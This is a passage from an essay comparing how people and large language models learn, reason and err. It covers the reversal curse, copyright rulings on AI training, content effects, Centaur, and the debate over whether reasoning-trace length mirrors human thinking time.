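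The reversal curse is usually mild in current models. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that followed the order of the Wikipedia text with questions that reversed it. Among the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent in the original order and 74 per cent in reverse. With a reasoning trace, the gap fell from 9 percentage points to 2. On multiple-choice questions, reverse order was no harder for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions but sometimes fail to retrieve it.

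The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. A model asked which of four bands played its first concert at the Boardwalk club could recall where each band first played, using only the forward link. It could also list candidates and check them in a reasoning trace. People do something similar when they find the letter before Q by reciting the alphabet from L. The training data may also have included many of the facts in both orders, so good results with Wikipedia facts don't show that models can reverse a fact that appeared in only one order.

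Controlled training suggests that language models often can't reverse a fact they have learned. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found accuracy near zero on reversed facts after ordinary next-token training. Accuracy rose when they hid words in the training sentences and trained the models to fill them in. On facts about invented celebrities, it reached 45 per cent for Gemma 3 4B and 86.4 per cent for BERT-Large, an older model that reads in both directions. Accuracy fell back to zero when they never hid the first name in the sentence. Even when the training worked, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if each model had stored two separate facts. Both models are small, and the analysis could have missed a complicated connection between the two states. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models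 via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's accuracy from near zero to 50 per cent by changing its training data.

Long takes the reversal curse as a sign that models store knowledge by a quite different mechanism from ours, and the results from small models support his view. This doesn't mean that models have no memory, but it undermines the inference, safe with people, that anyone who can state a fact in one direction can also state it in the other. If a pupil says that Olaf Scholz was the ninth chancellor of Germany, the teacher needn't check whether the pupil can also name the ninth chancellor. A company that trains a model on its staff handbook should test the model in both directions, or put the relevant page in the prompt, where models can reverse facts easily.

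### Both learn by reading

A child who reads a book about volcanoes and a model trained on the same book may both be able to answer questions about lava afterwards. In that sense, both have learned by reading. But the model trains on far more text than the child encounters. Oh and Linzen compare the roughly 100 million words a child encounters with the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3, about 150,000 times as many. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need over 100,000 years to read 15 trillion words.

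Children and language models also learn things in a different order. By the time a child learns to read, she has spent years seeing, touching and talking about the things the words describe. She knows that bananas are yellow because she has seen some. A text-only model starts with the words. Long adds that if models ever had experiences, these would have to build on language. Many current models also train on pictures, which narrows this gap but doesn't give them a child's early years without language.

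Children learn much of what they know from other people responding to them, and this seems to matter even when the language they hear is the same. In 2003, Patricia Kuhl and colleagues reported that nine-month-old American babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after twelve sessions with Mandarin speakers, while babies who got the same material from video or audio recordings showed no measurable learning. Pretraining a language model is more like playing the recordings. Post-training does include feedback, but developers choose the tasks, and the model can't point at an object and wait for someone to name it.

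A child keeps learning after she closes the book, whereas a model's weights don't change unless its developer trains it again. During training, though, models retain text unusually well. According to Oh and Linzen, they can memorize some passages after a handful of exposures.

None of these differences affect the claim that a system can gain knowledge from text, because the model's correct answers about volcanoes are enough evidence for it. But they are serious objections to the claim that children learn as models do. In copyright disputes, the claim is that developers may train on books without permission, and judges have disagreed about which differences matter to it.

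### Learning to write in court

American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Courts weigh several factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on authors' claims against AI developers and disagreed about whether training AI is comparable to human learning.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup likened the company's models to a reader who wants to become a writer. He called it unthinkable to charge people each time they recalled a book or drew on it in their own work. The authors suing Anthropic also feared a flood of competing books, which Alsup compared to complaining about teaching schoolchildren to write well. He ruled that the training was fair use but that Anthropic's library of pirated copies was not. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

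Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren. He wrote that a single person with a language model could produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time. Meta still won, because the authors who sued had not presented enough evidence that this was harming their sales. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on the evidence in each case.

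The US Copyright Office had already objected to the analogy in a report that May. It pointed out that learning doesn't excuse all copying even for people, so a student may not copy every book in a library to educate herself. It also argued that people keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training involves perfect copies and produces a system that works at superhuman speed and scale. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not.

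However, the perfect copies are in the developer's collection of training text. The model's weights hold a compressed record of that text, and most of what a model writes is not a copy of anything, as Lin notes. So the Office's contrast is convincing about how developers assemble the text but less convincing about what the model retains.

Alsup and Chhabria could agree on every fact about how models and children learn, and agree to call both "learning", and still disagree about copyright. If 30 pupils each write a novel every ten years, the class adds three novels a year to the market. One user with a model could add that many in a day. This difference is relevant if copyright protects authors from that kind of competition as well as from copying. Alsup thought it protects them only from copying, while Chhabria counted the competition as harm.

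In a more recent ruling, on 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided against a developer in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) describes this as the first decision on AI training by a US appeals court. Ross had trained a legal search system partly on 2,243 headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in the Westlaw database. The court found that this was not fair use, since Ross built the system to compete with Westlaw. But according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that the case was not about generative AI. Ross's product retrieved passages from court opinions and didn't generate text.

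In early November, a group of cases against OpenAI was still before a federal court in New York. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, argues that training on copyrighted material is fair use. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told the court that training doesn't give the works a new purpose and that a market for licensing them already exists. If the judge accepts the licensing argument, it won't matter much how closely training resembles reading.

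### Describing people as language models

Long's defender asks, "aren't humans just predicting the next token?" The question is meant to raise the standing of models, but it describes people as if they were models. In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) uses the title word for the biased belief that human cognition works like a large language model. Capraro, who also co-wrote the reply to Chen and colleagues about general intelligence, thinks people may come to this belief in two ways. They may hear a machine talk as people do and infer that people think as it does. They may also pick up the vocabulary used for models, and start to speak of a friend's "training data" or call a false memory a "hallucination". Earlier generations borrowed their picture of the mind from hydraulics, clockwork and computers.

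Inferring that a person works like a model because the two produce similar sentences is the ascription fallacy in reverse. If similar sentences don't show that a model works like a person, they don't show the reverse either.

Capraro says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or how it affects people, and he offers its effects as hypotheses. One is that a doctor who thought of patients mainly as sources of text might miss that someone who describes her symptoms calmly and clearly looks much worse than she did last week. Another is that employers who see staff as producers of documents will find them easier to replace. Researchers could test the idea by having some people use a chatbot and then asking them how human thinking works.

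The bias Capraro describes needs to be distinguished from a reasonable scientific view. He accepts that people also predict, imitate and recombine what they have learned, and objects only when someone inflates such similarities into a general account of the mind. But by calling the belief biased, he makes its being mistaken part of the definition. Sripada's claim that people and models share some principles of cognition may be wrong, but he supports it with experiments on memory, attention and reading. Someone who says her brother is "just autocomplete" usually has less evidence, having noticed only that he repeats himself.

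## Whether similar answers and errors show a shared capacity

A teacher who suspects one pupil of copying from another looks at the mistakes they share, because two pupils who know the material will agree on the right answers anyway. If every question has one right option and three wrong ones, and both pupils missed the same ten questions, the chance that they would pick the same wrong option every time by choosing among the wrong ones at random is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000. Mistakes that people and language models share can also be informative, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than to be right.

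A shared error is strong evidence of a shared way of thinking only when neither copying nor the question itself is likely to have produced it. A teacher who finds the same mistake in two pupils' work may conclude that one copied the other. Language models train on human writing, mistakes included, so a model may reproduce an error without having whatever causes it in people. Some questions also invite a particular mistake. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people say that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. Any system that simply subtracted one number from the other would give the same wrong answer.

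### Arguments with believable conclusions

Many people accept the argument that some students write essays because all students read and some people who read write essays. They are much less likely to accept that some students are professors because all students read and some people who read are professors. Both arguments have the same invalid form, since the readers who write essays or are professors may not be students. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time. Psychologists call the influence of a problem's subject matter on people's reasoning a content effect.

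Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022). They first tested only models, then added nearly a thousand people in a later version of the paper. They wrote new problems so that the models couldn't have seen them in training, and gave each logical form a believable, an unbelievable and a nonsense version. On very easy problems, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, people and models were usually right whatever the content. On arguments like the one about students, people and all five models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. Within each type of problem, the items that people found hard also tended to be hard for the models, which is a closer match than similar average accuracy.

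The match was looser on the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose D and 3, the two cards named in the rule. They do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be 21 or older and the cards show a beer, a soda and two ages. Models also did better with realistic rules, but when they were wrong, they chose the two named cards less often than people did and more often chose a card like F, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back. Lampinen and colleagues add that the models' errors looked more human in some cases under a different scoring method, so the comparison depends partly on how researchers derive an answer from a model's probabilities.

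Two explanations have been suggested for the shared effect. Models may have copied bad inferences from people's writing. Or people and models may both have learned that believable conclusions are usually true, which makes belief a useful guide in everyday life and in predicting text. If the second explanation is right, people and models would share a principle of the kind Sripada has in mind. To decide between the two, researchers would have to train models on text with and without such bad inferences.

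Those models are now several generations old. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that researchers have since found content effects in other forms of inference. The strongest models, however, now show almost none. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh gave 14 models 160 short arguments, half of them about invented things such as "blargs". On average, accuracy was 10.8 percentage points higher when logic and believability agreed than when they conflicted. The gap was under 2 points for the four most accurate models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

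The largest gaps are misleading. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which put 64 invalid arguments among the 82 problems where logic and belief agreed, but only 20 among the 78 where they conflicted. A model that called every argument invalid, whether or not its conclusion was believable, would score 78 per cent on the first group and 26 per cent on the second, a gap of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, calling 84 per cent of the valid arguments invalid. The small gaps in the best models are more reliable, because those models got almost every problem right.

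Developers can also keep a conclusion's believability from affecting the final verdict. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system in which a parser turns each argument into logical formulas, and a theorem-proving program decides whether the argument is valid without using the meanings of words like "student" or "professor".

People can also learn to resist content effects, though less completely. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which even academic mathematicians got the abstract card task right less than half the time. The resemblance between people and models was therefore real, but it seems to have been limited to a stage in the models' development, as with centre-embedded sentences. Its disappearance makes content effects poor evidence that the best models reason as people do, but it is no reason to deny that those models can reason, since logic teachers try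 to teach students to ignore irrelevant content.

### Small changes to a familiar task

Researchers can also change a familiar task slightly and see whether the system still answers correctly. Someone who understands addition can work out 27 + 15 in base 9, where each column carries at nine instead of ten. Seven and five make twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so the answer is 43 instead of 42. A system that had mostly learned the answers to ordinary sums would do much worse in base 9 than in base 10. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) reports tests of this kind on GPT-4 and three other models, covering arithmetic, logic, programming and drawing. The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks but worse than on the ordinary versions, which suggested that they relied at least partly on methods that worked only for the ordinary versions.

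McCoy's cipher test, in which GPT-4 decoded likely sentences far more often than unlikely ones, is of the same kind, as is Lewis and Mitchell's test with a shuffled alphabet. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) reply that language models can solve the shuffled puzzles too. But their models had a program to do the counting, while people in Lewis and Mitchell's experiments did well without one. The reply is therefore stronger evidence that models can see an analogy than that they solve the puzzles as people do.

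A drop in accuracy doesn't by itself separate models from people. A shopkeeper who adds prices instantly will be slow and unreliable in base 9, and in the card task people fail at a problem they can solve when it is about beer. A fair test has to give people the altered version too, and should check what other demands the change adds. Hu and Frank found that asking a model for a verdict can hide knowledge that its probabilities reveal, and that such demands lower performance more in smaller models and those with less training. A failure with the shuffled alphabet might come from the effort of keeping track of an unfamiliar order. Researchers can test this separately by asking which letter comes two places after another, with no analogy involved.

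Some of these failures have faded. In Poddar and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same verdict on an argument and its nonsense version 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 per cent for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that reasoning models cope better with questions about what other people believe, but does not establish how large the effect is. Other failures have lasted longer. When McCoy's group tested OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it did much better than earlier models on unusual tasks but still did best when the right answer was a likely piece of text. More recent models also have uneven abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, failed to notice that no bar was tilted. A failure found in GPT-4 may therefore not hold for language models in general, and a model that passes the old altered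 tasks may still fail the next one.

### The same kinds of mistake on different puzzles

The most detailed comparison of human and machine errors uses the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Because the solver draws the answer cell by cell, it can be wrong in an enormous number of ways.

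LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, collected thousands of wrong answers to grid puzzles from people and from two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. To try to find the rule behind each answer, they started from a program that solves the puzzle, had a language model propose small edits to it, and kept only the edited programs that produced exactly the same wrong grid. In one puzzle, the solver must colour the least common shape red and the rest blue. The most frequent wrong answer fits a program that colours the rightmost shape red, a rule that works for the first two examples but not the third.

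This method reproduced about half of people's wrong answers and between 51 and 63 per cent of the models'. For both, the programs that produced wrong answers tended to be simpler than the correct one. On the puzzles with hand-written programs, the programs that reproduced people's errors were 19 per cent shorter on average. Because editing shortens programs anyway, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure on correct answers, and those programs became only 5 per cent shorter. People and models also often settled on rules that fitted some of the examples. The most common mistake for both was to apply the right operation using the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape.

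However, people and models often failed on different puzzles. The correlation between how often people solved each puzzle and how often a model did was 0.30 to 0.34. Correlations between models were higher, at 0.49 to 0.82, though three of the four were GPT-OSS-120B at different levels of reasoning effort. The mistakes also differed slightly. Models more often added unnecessary arithmetic, while people more often left out a drawing or colouring step. Given a human error and a model error on the same puzzle, a program could tell which was which 65 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. It was less successful with errors from the two most accurate set-ups.

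Similar mistakes are weaker evidence of a shared capacity than they may seem. Almost any solver with limited time would do well to try simple rules first and stop at one that fits most of what it has seen. The method also starts from the correct rule and allows only a few edits, so it misses mistakes further from that rule, which could be where people and models differ most. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people and models may search for rules with different built-in preferences, which would explain how they can make similar mistakes but struggle with different puzzles.

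### When a human exam is a fair test of a model

How models go wrong also affects what their right answers mean. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that an exam written for people is a valid test of a model only if the model misunderstands things as people do. An exam includes only a tiny share of the possible questions about a subject. It works because people misunderstand the subject in a limited number of ways, and its questions detect most of them.

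Suppose pupils who misunderstand haiku believe either that the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables or that any poem of three lines will do. One question is then enough to find them. Ask whether a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is a haiku, and only a pupil who knows the correct pattern of 5, 7 and 5 will say no. Mancoridis and colleagues call a smallest set of questions that does this a keystone. If F is the set of ways people interpret a concept and f* is the correct one, then S is a keystone when, for every f in F,

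if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S, then f = f*

A model might misinterpret haiku in a way that isn't in F, perhaps by rejecting the poem above but accepting one with lines of 6, 7 and 5 syllables. It would then pass the test despite misunderstanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

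"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" measures how often models define a concept correctly but fail to use it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct. When tested on the concepts they had defined correctly, the models were wrong about 28 per cent of the time when deciding whether something was an example, and 40 per cent of the time when producing or editing an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and then failed to complete a poem in that scheme.

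*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorize definitions all the time without being able to apply them. It also points out that Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how often people who give a correct definition make the same mistakes. They give examples of errors they think no competent person would make, but examples can't show how large the difference between people and models is. Rhyme may also be an unfair test, because a text model receives tokens and not sounds, though this doesn't explain the errors in game theory.

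Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to write an example or non-example of a concept and then classify what they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and the reasoning model o3-mini about 1.5 per cent. This test is informative without a human baseline, because a model that rejects its own example has made a mistake in either writing or classifying it. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o in another test, in which models wrote and answered new questions on a topic and then graded the answers.

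The formal argument is sound, but its conclusion is a little too strong. An exam can be valid for a model whose misunderstandings are nothing like ours, provided that its questions catch those misunderstandings too. The argument does rule out using a human exam without checking this. Mancoridis and colleagues made the test harder to pass by requiring several correct classifications as well as a definition, but this improved predictions of later success only modestly. Their models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates may be out of date, but the need to check still applies to any system that may go wrong in unfamiliar ways.

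### The same verdict by different routes

People and models can also give the same answers but reach them differently. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Edoardo Loru and colleagues compared six language models' ratings of the reliability of news sites with ratings by experts and non-experts. The models and the non-experts followed the same procedure of choosing criteria, looking up material and justifying their ratings. The ratings often agreed, but the criteria differed. The models seemed to rely more on words and associations typical of reliable or unreliable sites, though the criteria a model states may not be what produced its rating. The same is true of people, as the shoppers with the identical stockings showed.

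Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, avoid this problem by inferring how a player reaches an answer from a long series of choices. In their game, four buttons light up red or green. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with up to three blocked on any round, and then has to name the odd one. The player gathers evidence by choosing which buttons to press, and makes an inference by naming the odd one.

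It is easy to say what the evidence supports at each point. All four buttons start with a probability of 1/4. If A shows red, the probability that A is the odd one becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.375

If A shows green, the probability for A becomes 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5), or about 0.06, so a single green light is more informative than a single red one. A perfect reasoner would name the button with the highest probability at the end. Comparing a player's final answer with the perfect reasoner's answer from the same button presses measures how well the player draws inferences. Comparing the player's presses with those of a program trained to play the game nearly perfectly measures how well the player gathers evidence.

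Forty-six people each played 100 games and named the right button about 61 per cent of the time. The best model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well, though the top quarter of the people scored roughly 7 points higher. Despite the similar scores, the best reasoning models were worse than skilled people at deciding which button to press, while they drew conclusions from their evidence at least as well as people did. Longer reasoning traces greatly improved the models' inference but made little difference to their evidence gathering.

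Guiomar and colleagues also fitted a simple model of memory to each player:

new total = (1 − β) × old total + latest evidence

A player with β at zero weighs all the evidence equally. One with a positive β gives early evidence less weight, and one with a negative β gives it more. More reasoning moved most of the reasoning models towards zero, and so closer to the skilled people. Guiomar and colleagues describe this as a closer alignment with human cognition. But zero is also the correct value, so players who get better at the game will approach it however they think. The resemblance in inference is therefore partly a result of both groups doing the task well. The weaker evidence gathering is more revealing, and also matters in practice. A doctor who interprets test results well but orders the wrong tests will miss diagnoses, and an exam that supplied the results wouldn't detect the problem.

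### Centaur

Guiomar and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the leading reasoning models resembled people more closely than models fine-tuned on human choices did. The fine-tuned models came from Binz and colleagues, who built Centaur. They trained it on transcripts of whole experimental sessions, adjusting only a small number of added weights and leaving the original Llama model's weights unchanged. Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it hadn't been trained on, even when the story around a task changed. Binz and colleagues presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition and claimed that the training brought its internal states closer to human brain activity.

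One task was central to both claims. In the two-step task, a player looking for treasure chooses between two rockets. Each flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other planet 30 per cent of the time. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may or may not hand over treasure, and each alien's generosity slowly changes. Suppose a player takes the rocket that usually goes to the red planet, lands on the blue one by chance and gets treasure there. Someone who repeats whatever paid off will take the same rocket again. Someone who plans will switch, because the other rocket is more likely to reach the blue planet. A planner who thinks the best alien on the blue planet pays out 80 per cent of the time, and the best on the red planet 40 per cent, values the rockets like this:

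- usually blue: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68
- usually red: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.52

People mix the two strategies, repeating and planning, in different proportions. When Centaur played the game by itself, repeated runs produced a similar spread, with some closer to repeating and others to planning. Repeating is the worse strategy, so Centaur matched people's imperfections as well as their successes. But Centaur had trained on people playing this very game and could have learned both from them, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be for most models. Centaur had also trained on the spaceship version of the game before it predicted choices in a version about magic carpets, where only the story was new.

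Da Pelo and colleagues also used the two-step task to compare Centaur with five general-purpose models that had a document about the task but no special training. They measured fit as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability a model gives to the choice a person made. Lower scores mean a better fit, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.693.

| System | Average −ln p | Typical probability of the person's choice |
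|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the document | 0.54 | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the document | 0.58 | 56% |
| Standard psychological model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1, the model Centaur started from | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick without the current trial's rewards | 0.67 | 51% |

The other three models fell between Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. By Da Pelo and colleagues' own approximate test, all five models except Maverick were significantly worse than Centaur. The comparison is also rough because they took Centaur's probabilities from its published results but estimated the other models' probabilities by asking each question 150 times and counting the answers.

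The last row of the table is the most important. The document stated which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which no player could know. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed this information, Maverick and GPT-5.1 did little better than chance. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ordinary model can match Centaur when given only the information people had. It does illustrate how different processes can produce a similar fit. People had to learn from experience which aliens were generous, while the models could look up which would give treasure, and both favoured similar choices.

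The evidence from brain scans has a similar weakness. Binz and colleagues predicted brain activity from Centaur's internal states, with a correlation that peaked at about 0.37. Da Pelo and colleagues asked models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions after each choice, and the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with real scans at 0.93. The two figures measure different things, and the models in the second study had seen an example of a typical pattern. Someone who has seen one weather map can predict every day that the mountains will be colder than the coast, and her map will correlate well with the real one even if she knows nothing about tomorrow's weather. High correlations between regions are therefore weak evidence of a brain-like process. Centaur's lower figure came from a different and more demanding test, so this objection doesn't refute it.

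Da Pelo and colleagues then used their plausibility score to compare Centaur with a theory of how people do the task. Centaur got 0.96 for matching human performance but only 0.17 for sharing human mechanisms, and 0.42 overall. It lost marks because its weights don't change during the game, it has no human-like limit on memory, and it has no explicit step that weighs each planet's value by the chance of reaching it. The memory limit is a clear difference. The other two are less certain, since a model can keep running estimates in its internal activity without changing its weights, and those estimates might include the values of the two rockets. Da Pelo and colleagues inferred from Centaur's design that it doesn't calculate such values. To find out, someone would have to look for them inside the model and test whether changing them changes which rocket it picks.

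## Whether similar thinking times show similar thinking

Two procedures that always give the same answers may still take different amounts of time, as bubble sort and merge sort do. Pylyshyn built a test of strong equivalence on this in his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*. If two systems use the same procedure, the problems that take one longer should also take the other longer, even if one system is faster overall. Suppose a person takes two seconds over one sum and four over another, while a machine takes two microseconds and four. Both need twice as long for the second sum, so the machine passes. If the machine took equally long over both, it would probably be using a different procedure.

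Timing can mislead even when the subjects are people. People who picture a map and shift their attention from one landmark to another take longer if the landmarks are further apart. Some psychologists concluded that people scan an inner picture. Pylyshyn replied that everyone knows longer distances take longer to cross, and that people may just be acting out this knowledge. When he had people imagine a light going off in one place and another coming on elsewhere, distance no longer affected how long they took. Times are therefore good evidence about a procedure only if they come from the work itself, not from a belief about how long it should take. The same worry applies to language models because they are trained on a lot of text about which problems are hard, including long worked solutions to the hard ones.

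### Seconds and tokens

In November 2025 Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published such a comparison in PNAS, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They gave people and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 seven kinds of problem: sums in numerals, sums in words, syllogisms, judgments about whether statements are consistent, questions about relations such as who is taller than whom, everyday physical and social inferences, and the coloured-grid puzzles of the ARC test. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they timed the people to the millisecond but counted the tokens in the model's reasoning traces, because a model's running time depends mostly on its hardware.

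Within a task, the problems that took people longer also tended to get longer traces. The correlation averaged 0.57, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. In a typical task, trace length therefore accounts for roughly a third of the variation in people's times (0.57 squared is about 0.32). Across the seven tasks, the correlation between average trace length and average human time was 0.97. Five other reasoning models showed the same pattern. DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for correct answers, not for taking as long as people do. This makes R1's match with people more interesting than Centaur's, which Centaur's training rewarded directly.

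The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks. Each of the seven points is an average, which hides any disagreement about particular problems. The tasks also differ enormously in how much work they take. Arithmetic took the least for both people and the model, and the grid puzzles took the most. Almost anything that can solve a grid puzzle will work longer on it than on a short sum.

One very large task can also produce a high correlation almost by itself. Suppose people need 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3 minutes for six tasks, and a model writes 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 pages. The correlation is zero. If a seventh task takes people 10 minutes and the model 10 pages, the correlation rises to 0.95. The grid puzzles probably don't explain everything in the real data, though. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) left those puzzles out, tested two other models on the remaining six tasks and still found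 a correlation of about 0.89.

The figure of 0.57 is better evidence because it comes from comparing problems of the same format. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, found a similar match in a task with no single right answer. The reasoning effort of three leading models predicted how long people took to make decisions about online content. Both people and models put in more effort when the important features were the same across the options, which left them less to base a decision on.

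### Three letters and three replies

PNAS published three critical letters in the first months of 2026, each with a reply from de Varda's group. Marin Dujmović compared the case to a bird and a car. Both take longer to cover longer distances, so their behaviour can correlate, but nobody would infer that they move by the same means. De Varda and colleagues answered that the match was still a fact worth explaining.

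Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, objected that the argument assumes a causal connection that nobody had tested. When they changed the reasoning-effort setting of another model, GPT-OSS-120B, its accuracy barely changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long traces for questions as trivial as 2 + 2. They suspected that it had learned how much text to produce for each type of question, whether or not it needed the text. De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that they are longer for sums with features that make them harder, such as more digits.

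The third critic, Yueqing Hu, suggested that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model continue without recording the computation behind the answer. The reply was that a trace can measure how much thinking a problem takes without accurately describing that thinking. If someone hums while she thinks, a listener can tell how long she is thinking, even though the tune has nothing to do with the problem.

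According to Hu and Wang's description of the replies, de Varda and colleagues now defend the match at the "rational rather than algorithmic level", which means roughly that people and models both put more work into problems that require more, whatever steps they take. That is a narrower claim than the original announcement suggested. MIT News had reported de Varda and Fedorenko as saying that the match shows one way reasoning models think like humans, although they added that it didn't mean the models were recreating human intelligence.

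The narrower claim is much easier to defend, but it doesn't establish what Pylyshyn's test was meant to establish, that two systems go through the same steps. If a walker and a cyclist both slow down on the same stretches of road, the likeliest explanation is hills. Similarly, a match between people and models may mainly show which problems are hard for anything that has to solve them in steps. Such a match is still informative, since an ordinary calculator takes no noticeable extra time on a hard sum.

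### Turning the effort up and down

Hu and Tianhong Wang then ran a follow-up using two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort. They expected the match to change with the setting if it depended on how much reasoning the models did. Correlations with people's times ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 depending on the task and model, but for any one task they were nearly the same at all three settings.

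Hu and Wang conclude that the match is stable. However, the effort setting barely changed the length of the traces. For arithmetic, the average length was practically the same at high effort as at low, and for the other tasks the change was small compared with the differences between tasks. The results therefore reveal little about whether the match would hold if the traces changed more. The statistical tests were also inconclusive, favouring no effect only slightly. Hu and Wang infer that the models learned in training how many tokens to use on each problem, and that the setting only limits the total. This fits the results, though both models come from one family.

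The arithmetic tests are more informative. They compared subtraction with addition, three numbers with two, two digits with one, and sums that require carrying with sums that don't. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder kind. Some of this is unsurprising, because adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two by nearly any method. Carrying is a better test because it makes a sum harder without making the question longer, as in 27 + 15 compared with 21 + 15. Carrying slowed people down reliably when the sums were written in numerals but not when they were written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern.

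This is the kind of specific quirk that Pylyshyn's test requires. The evidence is weaker, though, because carrying is also an explicit step in the written method that models learned from people's worked examples. And an effect too small to detect in words may still exist in people, the model or both.

An earlier experiment by Hu's group makes pure imitation a less likely explanation. Developers often make a cheaper model by training it to copy the traces of a reasoning model. The copies still wrote long traces, but their correlation with people's times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied. So copying the style of careful reasoning isn't enough to reproduce the match, and training with rewards for correct answers seems to contribute to it, though the copies may also just have been weaker models.

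### Successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle

Suppose two students both spend longest on question 9. One gives up after five minutes if she is stuck, but carries on for ten if she is making progress. The other finishes in five minutes if he sees the answer, and otherwise keeps writing until time runs out. Their average times could still rank all the questions in the same order, so a correlation across questions would not reveal the difference.

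Han-yu Wang of the University of Hong Kong (not Hu's co-author) looked for this difference in the data that de Varda's group had released, in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026). The main test used 400 grid puzzles, about 4,100 human attempts and six reasoning models. Across puzzles, trace length went up with human time, but the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about a quarter longer than their failed ones, whereas the models' traces were about a quarter longer when they failed.

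Simple averages hide the human half of this result, which is that people who solve a given puzzle tend to spend longer on it than people who fail. People also take longer on hard puzzles and fail them more often, which raises the average time of failed attempts. The two effects nearly cancel out, so the overall average times for success and failure are almost equal.

Wang suggests an explanation from the economics of effort. It pays to continue while

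E[V(next) − V(now)] > κ

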